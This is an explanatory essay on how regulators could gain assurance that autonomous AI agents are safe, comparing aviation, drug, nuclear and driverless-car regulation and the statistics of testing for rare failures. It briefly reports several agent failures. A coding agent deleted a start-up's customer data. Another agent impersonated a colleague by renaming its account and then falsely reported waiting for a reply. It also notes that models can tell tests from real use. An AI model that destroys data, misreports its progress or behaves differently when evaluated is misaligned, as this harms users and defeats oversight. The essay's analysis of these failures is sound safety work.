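# Can autonomous AI be shown to be safe enough for regulators?

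## What does it mean to assure a regulator that an autonomous AI system is safe?

An autonomous AI system, or agent, is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. A typical agent in 2026 combines a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, with software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes agents as increasingly powerful and common, in an industry that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices.

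Lawmakers in several countries now want proof that autonomous AI systems are safe. The technical term for this is assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system meets a written safety requirement.

### What makes a system autonomous

A company that sells booking software might use an agent to maintain it. The agent reads incoming bug reports, finds the faulty code, writes a fix, runs the company's tests and installs the new version on the servers that customers use. An engineer set the goal months ago and reads a summary on Fridays. If the same language model only suggested fixes and the engineer typed them in, the company would have an assistant rather than an autonomous system.

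Autonomy therefore depends on how people set a system up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The engineer with the Friday summaries is close to an observer. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy but very little power to do harm. A regulator could ask for less autonomy or fewer tools without asking anyone to train a different model.

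*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent." OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The definition used in a statute determines which products the law covers.

The maintenance agent has real counterparts. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped three months of customer data at the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* for the French news site Numerama. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him.

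### Why autonomy makes assurance harder

A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but several of an agent's actions may take effect before anyone looks. Testers also see only a tiny sample of the possible sequences of actions. If the maintenance agent had only ten options at each step, a twenty-step repair could unfold in 10²⁰ ways.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose each step has the same independent chance ε of going wrong and nobody repairs mistakes. The chance of finishing n steps correctly is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred, and almost zero for a thousand. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats this formula as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. Real runs tend to either finish well or go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

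Measurements suggest that agents' errors lead to further errors. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but rarely catch or reverse an early one. The two findings are compatible if an uncaught error makes later steps go wrong.

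Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced this process in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* by having an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The study covered only failures, so it gives no failure rate, and newer agents may recover more often. Its findings about repair are awkward for a regulator, because returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault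 lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. Resetting an agent also does not restore a database it has deleted.

What the maintenance agent does on Tuesday also depends on the bug reports customers wrote on Monday, its own changes from last week, and perhaps messages from other companies' agents. A test that leaves these out examines a different situation from the one the agent will work in. Evidence about the underlying model does not automatically apply to the agent either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. The maintenance agent also runs for months, but according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), existing benchmarks cover episodes lasting minutes.

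### Safe, shown to be safe, compliant, trusted

Suppose the maintenance agent would never lose a customer's data in ten years of work. In that respect, it is safe. Showing that it is safe requires evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports that conclusion. An agent can be safe without anyone being able to show it, which is common with new technology.

Compliance means following a rule, such as one that requires vendors to test an agent before release and log its actions. A vendor can do both and still sell a dangerous product. For this reason, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that a developer's argument must conclude that the system is safe enough, not merely that it was tested. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that even these arguments can become "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision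 somebody has already made. They compare AI systems with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument that a plane is safe.

There is still a decent case for compliance, because an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a test took place, and companies know in advance what the law expects. But a rule protects people only to the extent that following it prevents harm, and there has been little time to find out which rules do that for agents.

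Finally, trust is an attitude people have. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) sets "justified trust" as the aim, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. Good marketing can produce unjustified trust, and one public accident can destroy trust in a product that deserved it.

### The five parts of an assurance standard

"The agent is safe" is too vague to prove or refute. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a final draft international standard, defines a claim more strictly, as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of some property, limits the uncertainty about that value, and holds for a stated time under stated conditions. Applied to safety law, a claim has to specify the type of harm, the tolerated level of harm, the confidence required and the conditions of use. The law also needs a fifth part, the burden of proof, which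 decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Here are all five for the maintenance agent, with invented figures.

| Part | Question | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What must not happen? | Permanent loss of customer data through the agent's actions |
| Tolerated level | How often is too often? | More than one loss per 100,000 repairs |
| Confidence | How sure must the reviewer be? | 95% sure that the true rate is within the limit |
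| Conditions of use | Where and when does the claim hold? | This model version, for twelve months, with backups the agent cannot delete |
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence settles nothing? | The vendor: the agent stays off live servers |

Naming the harm also leaves out other harms, so an agent that meets this standard could still leak customer data to a stranger without the vendor breaking any promise.

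The tolerated level is how often the agent may cause losses, while the confidence is how strongly the evidence shows that it stays within that limit. People often confuse the two. A vendor with ten clean repairs may have an agent well within the limit but be far from able to prove it. The level is also a ceiling on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, so the vendor gets credit for the backups. The figures would be very different for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the unacceptable level begins at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

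Restricting the conditions of use often gives a company the most safety for the least money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of an AI system's setting that affect how bad a loss of control could be: the criticality of the systems it interacts with, its access to resources and channels, and its permissions to take particular actions. Removing the permission to delete backups may protect the booking company's customers more than another month of testing would. But such restrictions narrow the safety claim, and when the vendor swaps in a new model, the old evidence no longer covers the product.

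The burden of proof can decide a case by itself, as a U.S. dispute over benzene showed. Studies had tied the chemical to leukaemia, mostly at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone clearly proves one, and it cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. The evidence had not changed, but the lead opinion put the burden on the regulator to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. It did not require anything approaching scientific certainty.

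For AI, Buhl and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer should assume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. This seems fair, because developers know the most about their systems and profit from them. The best objection is that a burden nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and the benzene regulator believed that no one could demonstrate absolute safety. This objection is strong if the law demands zero risk, but much weaker if the law allows a set level of risk above zero. Even then, a developer may be unable to produce the evidence that its system meets that level.

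### Who does what

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the argument and gathers the evidence, an independent reviewer such as an auditor looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker, who may be a regulator, accepts or rejects it. The regulator also turns statutes into requirements that companies can follow. Under the UK government's guide, accreditation bodies check the auditors and standards bodies supply the agreed criteria, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance." The business that uses the agent also has a role, since it controls many of the conditions of use. The dispute over PocketOS was largely about how to divide responsibility between the vendor and the customer.

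Lawmakers first choose which harms matter and who carries the burden of proof, and they either set the tolerated level of risk or decide who will. If they do neither, someone else sets the level, possibly the developer. In the benzene case, Justice William Rehnquist argued that leaving this choice open was unconstitutional. He agreed that the rule should be struck down, but on the ground that Congress had handed a legislative choice to the regulator by giving no indication of where on the continuum of relative safety to set the standard.

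### The informed lawmaker

An informed lawmaker is one who understands what the evidence for a safety claim shows and what it leaves open. Few legislators are this informed on every subject, so the idea is more useful as a test of whether a claim would still persuade someone who knew the limits of the evidence.

Suppose the vendor announces that its agent completed 500 test repairs without losing any data. Before accepting this as proof of safety, an informed lawmaker would ask how long the repairs took, whether the agent had the same permissions as on live servers, who picked the tasks, and whether the vendor has changed the model since. She would also know that models have become better at telling tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. If her questions reduce the claim to "the agent handled 500 short tasks in a copy of our system", that narrower claim may still be true and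 useful.

This test is meant to catch what *Position* (2026) calls "fragile assurance", which is treating informative but under-evidenced methods as more conclusive than they are. The paper argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now demand, and that part of the remedy is for governments to stop demanding claims that no present method can support.

The test isn't impossible to pass, because a lawmaker who knows every limitation of the evidence may still be willing to act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. An informed lawmaker faces the same dilemma, and may accept a modest claim under tight conditions while rejecting a sweeping one.

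### Why "safe" means "safe enough"

Any agent that can change live software has some chance of damaging it, and everything else people do carries some risk too. The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the British regulator revised in 1992, states that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and the lead opinion in the benzene case held that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free". The British document also distinguishes accepting a risk from tolerating it. People who accept a risk take it pretty much as it is. People who tolerate one live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and keep trying to reduce it. The booking company's customers might therefore tolerate the agent for the sake of faster repairs without finding the risk acceptable.

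Deciding how much risk to tolerate is partly a technical question, because somebody has to estimate the risk and the cost of lowering it. It is also political, because the people who benefit are often not those exposed to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a dam, which endangers people who live nearby and benefits many who live further away. The company using the maintenance agent saves on wages, while its customers, most of whom never chose the arrangement, could lose their records. The people exposed to a catastrophic risk from a frontier model would include some who have never used AI.

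The British regulator held that judging whether a risk is tolerable is not a matter "for experts alone", though many experts at the time thought the public could not grasp figures about risk, and some said openly that discussion would only provoke objections. The people who bear the risk are entitled to the best technical advice, and society should settle the question through public debate, representative institutions and the courts, as it settles other large transfers of benefit and cost. In engineering, the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft likewise defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society". A parliament can properly decide that one lost database in 100,000 repairs is tolerable, but it cannot establish by a vote that the agent meets that limit.

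## What proof of safety do regulators accept for aircraft, medicines, reactors and driverless cars?

The aviation, drug and nuclear industries have had decades to work out how a company can show that its product stays within a tolerated level of risk. Their regulators all put the burden of proof on the company seeking approval, but they accept very different kinds of evidence. Driverless cars are the closest comparison for AI agents because they are autonomous AI systems that regulators already license.

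### Aircraft

American and European rules require any catastrophic failure of an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is roughly one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure from accident records and a guess at how many such types there are. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, so 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

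A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test, so manufacturers calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent one with the same failure rate can take over, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Much of the work is showing that the two computers are independent and do not, for example, share a power supply.

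Regulators accept evidence of how carefully developers built aircraft software, because software does not wear out and engineers do not give it a failure rate. DO-178C, the industry standard, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

Machine learning breaks this chain, because nobody writes the rule by which a neural network recognises a runway. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks instead for "learning assurance", which includes controls on the training data and evidence that the model works on data it has not seen. The guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, in systems that assist people or work alongside them. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI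 that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Neither document would allow a language-model agent to fly an airliner by itself. The European agency put its first proposed AI rules out for consultation in November 2025.

After approval, manufacturers and airlines report defects, and regulators can order repairs or ground a whole type of aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

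### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated group of patients. It has no single limit on harm, so it may approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. The main evidence comes from controlled trials. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that any large difference in results is probably due to the drug.

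Since 1962, US law has required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of new drugs, and the FDA traditionally took the plural to mean at least two successful trials. By the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance in two. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and it often did so for cancers and rare diseases. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default.

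The case for the change is that two badly designed trials can agree and both be wrong, and that knowledge of how a drug works can partly replace a second trial. The drawback is that approval now depends more on the confirmatory evidence, which is harder to quantify.

Trials also miss rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no case. Companies therefore have to report side effects after approval, and the FDA can demand further studies, add warnings or withdraw the drug. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

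A regulator could test an AI agent with a controlled trial, as is done for medicines, by randomly assigning software repairs to the agent or to human engineers. But a vendor may replace the model inside an agent several times a year, while a pill keeps the same formula after approval.

### Reactors

Nuclear engineers can't run a controlled trial of meltdowns, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one outage in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. That sequence would damage the reactor core about once in 200,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences to get the total risk.

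The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. A plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and its operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The commission's staff use a working target of less than one instance of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. These goals are not licence conditions. An applicant must provide "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, and must also follow engineering rules about backup systems, whatever its risk calculations show.

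Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards understates the risk when one event can defeat several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those reactors were built to standards other than the American goals, so this record doesn't test those goals directly. It is still a good reason to use the calculations more to find weak points than to forecast accidents. The commission also stations inspectors at every American plant and can order a shutdown.

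Applying the method to an AI agent would require knowing the probability of each kind of error the model could make. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but an agent's developers may have only a few months of records on a model they are about to replace.

### Driverless cars and the careful, competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.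 Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and crash figures become available only after the cars are on the road. Assessors would instead look at behaviour, including whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys temporary restrictions at roadworks and follows instructions from the emergency services. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people.

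According to *Automated vehicles*, if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the argument. A driving test works for people because someone who can handle forty minutes of traffic can usually handle situations that didn't come up in the test. A machine's abilities may be much more uneven than a person's. The Act provides a check by requiring the government to report every year on how the fleet performs.

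A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm Sidley, emphasises that the draft requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use, instead of setting one performance figure. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while the British government expected early 2027, possibly because the forum adopted two legal instruments.

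This approach suits a technology that differs from one company to the next, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that the new regulation has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Japan noted that some newer cars use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from perception to decisions, which makes it hard to tell why a car did something or what caused an accident. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

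### California's permits

The U.S. federal government does not approve driverless cars before they go on the road, and its guidance, which it is now updating, is voluntary. California does require approval, under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 and summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles in each phase and prepare a safety case.

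Fifty thousand miles is too little driving to show much about injury crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, estimates that human drivers in its cities are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a human driver would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed four times as often would still have almost an even chance of finishing the phase without an injury crash. The mileage requirement can reveal a very dangerous car, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

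The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the safety case to address "artificial intelligence safety" as well as cybersecurity and the reliability of the hardware and software. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. The company must also define the roads and conditions in which its cars will drive, and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those limits. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge fares, and it approved a Waymo filing in August (CPUC, 2026).

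After approval, companies report collisions, mileage, system failures and cars that get stuck. The DMV can reduce a fleet, close certain roads to it or suspend the permit. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once and hold any hearing afterwards. The company then has to show why a suspension should not continue. The state had used similar powers before. In 2023, the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, for commercial deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly. It did so after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

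### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

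Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, and the true percentage of unreported crashes may vary by city. Even without any adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

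*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the finding. The researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

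This is much better evidence than exists for any general-purpose AI agent, but its scope is fairly narrow. It covers city streets with almost no snow and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo has not driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths. It also compares its cars with the average driver, including drunk drivers, which is an easier standard than Britain's careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

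The record also combines many versions of the software. Before each release, Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether the new version is safe enough. It uses the record only afterwards, to check whether its process has worked.

Regulators cannot run this check on every company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The researchers had mileage for only one company in the study, Waymo, which publishes the figure voluntarily. IIHS concludes that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

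### The freeway ban and the recalls

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

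Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states. It had offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had stopped its California freeway service for the second time in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

If Waymo's cars crash far less than human drivers, the freeway ban could make people less safe by putting some passengers back into human-driven cars. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

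But the 82% figure excludes freeways, and Waymo has not published a freeway comparison. Construction workers are also the people most at risk when a car enters a closed lane, and a good average for all road users is little evidence that they are safe. The DMV could impose the restriction without showing that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall. Under California's rules, the restriction stays until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem, so Waymo still bears the burden of proof after approval.

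The ban also covered only one type of road. The DMV imposed it six days after the Route 101 incident and let the service continue on city streets. A regulator can limit a ban this way only if the permit describes separate conditions of use and the company can enforce them.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not approve cars in advance, but it can order a recall that requires the manufacturer to fix a safety defect. For a driverless car, the fix is often a software update. A whole fleet can run the same software, so a flaw may affect thousands of cars, but a good update can repair them all. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some of them had driven past stopped school buses. By the end of November 2026 it had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to the car news site Carscoops. California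 may suspend the affected cars immediately if a recall concerns their automated driving.

### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Regulators in all four industries approve a product for a defined use. A drug is approved for a stated purpose, even though doctors may prescribe it for others, and a robotaxi is approved for a mapped area. But a general-purpose agent might plan a holiday and then rewrite payroll software. Its developer cannot list the conditions of use in advance, so it is unclear what a test would have to cover.

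Aviation and nuclear engineers also know a lot about how their machines fail, because investigators have studied accidents for decades. AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Many of their failures happen inside private companies, which may have no duty to report them.

Regulators also often lack a baseline of human performance to compare an AI system with. Police record car crashes, but nobody keeps a national register of databases that software engineers accidentally delete. Even perfect records of human performance would not provide a baseline for a catastrophe that an AI system might cause but no person could.

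The power to withdraw approval is easier to reproduce. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone the same day, and a law could let a regulator order that. Withdrawing a model that anyone can download is much harder, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

But a company could regain most of these features by restricting an agent to one task. The vendor of the booking company's maintenance agent could limit it to one code base, log every failure and near miss, compare its rate of data loss with that of the company's engineers, and give the regulator a way to have it shut down. The agent would then be in much the same position as a robotaxi. Waymo did not have to prove that its software was safe for every possible use of AI before it could carry passengers in Phoenix.

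The reply is right about many commercial agents, but it depends on whether the restriction holds. A driverless car can stay off freeways by following a map, but it has to recognise a construction closure before it can avoid it. Telling an agent to "avoid risky changes" is like the construction closure, because the agent has to judge which changes are risky. Taking away its permission to delete backups is more like removing freeways from the map, provided the agent cannot restore the permission itself. A regulator can give a lot of credit for limits that other software enforces, but should give much less for limits that depend on the agent's own judgement. Restriction also makes agents less useful to the many customers who buy a general-purpose agent because it can do tasks that nobody listed in advance.

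## How much testing would show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

Once a parliament has decided to tolerate one lost database in 100,000 repairs, the obvious way to check whether the maintenance agent meets that limit is to have it do repairs and count the losses. A short calculation shows that this would take a large number of repairs.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose the agent loses data in any one repair with probability p, and one repair has no effect on the next. As with the steps of a long task, the chance of n clean repairs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence needs a run so long that an agent with failure rate p would get through it only 5% of the time:

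(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/p.

The vendor therefore needs about 300,000 clean repairs. Its 500 clean test repairs show only that the loss rate is probably below 0.6%, which is 600 times the limit. If the test permits one loss, it needs about 474,000 repairs. Even an agent ten times safer than the limit has about a one-in-four chance of failing the 300,000-repair test by losing data at least once.

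The 95% means that an unsafe agent would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent is safe is a different figure, because it also depends on how plausible its safety was before testing.

### An aircraft, a car and an AI agent

If a failure is allowed at most once in a billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion flight hours without that failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 34 years to fly that many hours.

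*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. For an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven close to 275 million miles, but largely by carrying passengers.

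An AI agent can do far more tasks in a day than a car can drive miles, which makes testing easier but also raises the number of failures in use. If an agent passes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures a day at 10 million tasks a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million test tasks without a dangerous failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) makes the same point about language models in general, that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

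### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single failure would take over a million years to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They then examined the usual ways of avoiding this wait.

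One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers worked through six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If the versions fail independently, the calculated risk is tiny, as it is with an aircraft's duplicate flight computers. But to confirm independence, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. And when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have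 if their failures were independent. AI developers who use one model to check another have the same problem, because a case that confuses the first model may well confuse the second.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it would need only 16 days of testing. This could help with agents. If the maintenance agent has to move a database to a new server once a month, its vendor can stage that decision thousands of times a day. But the staged version has to resemble the real one, and somebody has to check every result.

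Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. They took an observer with no prior knowledge, who considers every failure rate equally plausible, and updated that belief after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand without failure and a 9% chance of running another ten thousand. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion.

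Neither paper rules out testing for less demanding targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In a week, a vendor could test a target of one data loss in 1,000 repairs.

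### Assumptions that agents break

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's summary of the RAND argument. The argument assumes that the system and how people use it stay the same, and it counts only accident-free driving as evidence. The first assumption is usually false for AI agents, so the 3/p rule underestimates how much testing the developer needs to do.

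Test tasks may not resemble real ones, and small differences can greatly change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in eight million to 28%. Asking each question only once is also misleading. The same model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not correct for that.

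The trials are often not independent either. Suppose the vendor builds its 10,000 test tasks from 100 templates, and the agent passes or fails all the tasks from a given template. The vendor then effectively has 100 trials, and its bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.03%. Failures can also be correlated after release. Unlike 10,000 engineers, who make different mistakes on different days, 10,000 copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the morning a supplier changes a file format. Failures on the worst day can therefore do great harm even if the average failure rate is low.

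A failure rate is less meaningful when attackers are trying to cause failures. If a harmful request succeeds once in a million attempts, someone who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A clever attacker needs fewer attempts and can then reuse or sell whatever worked.

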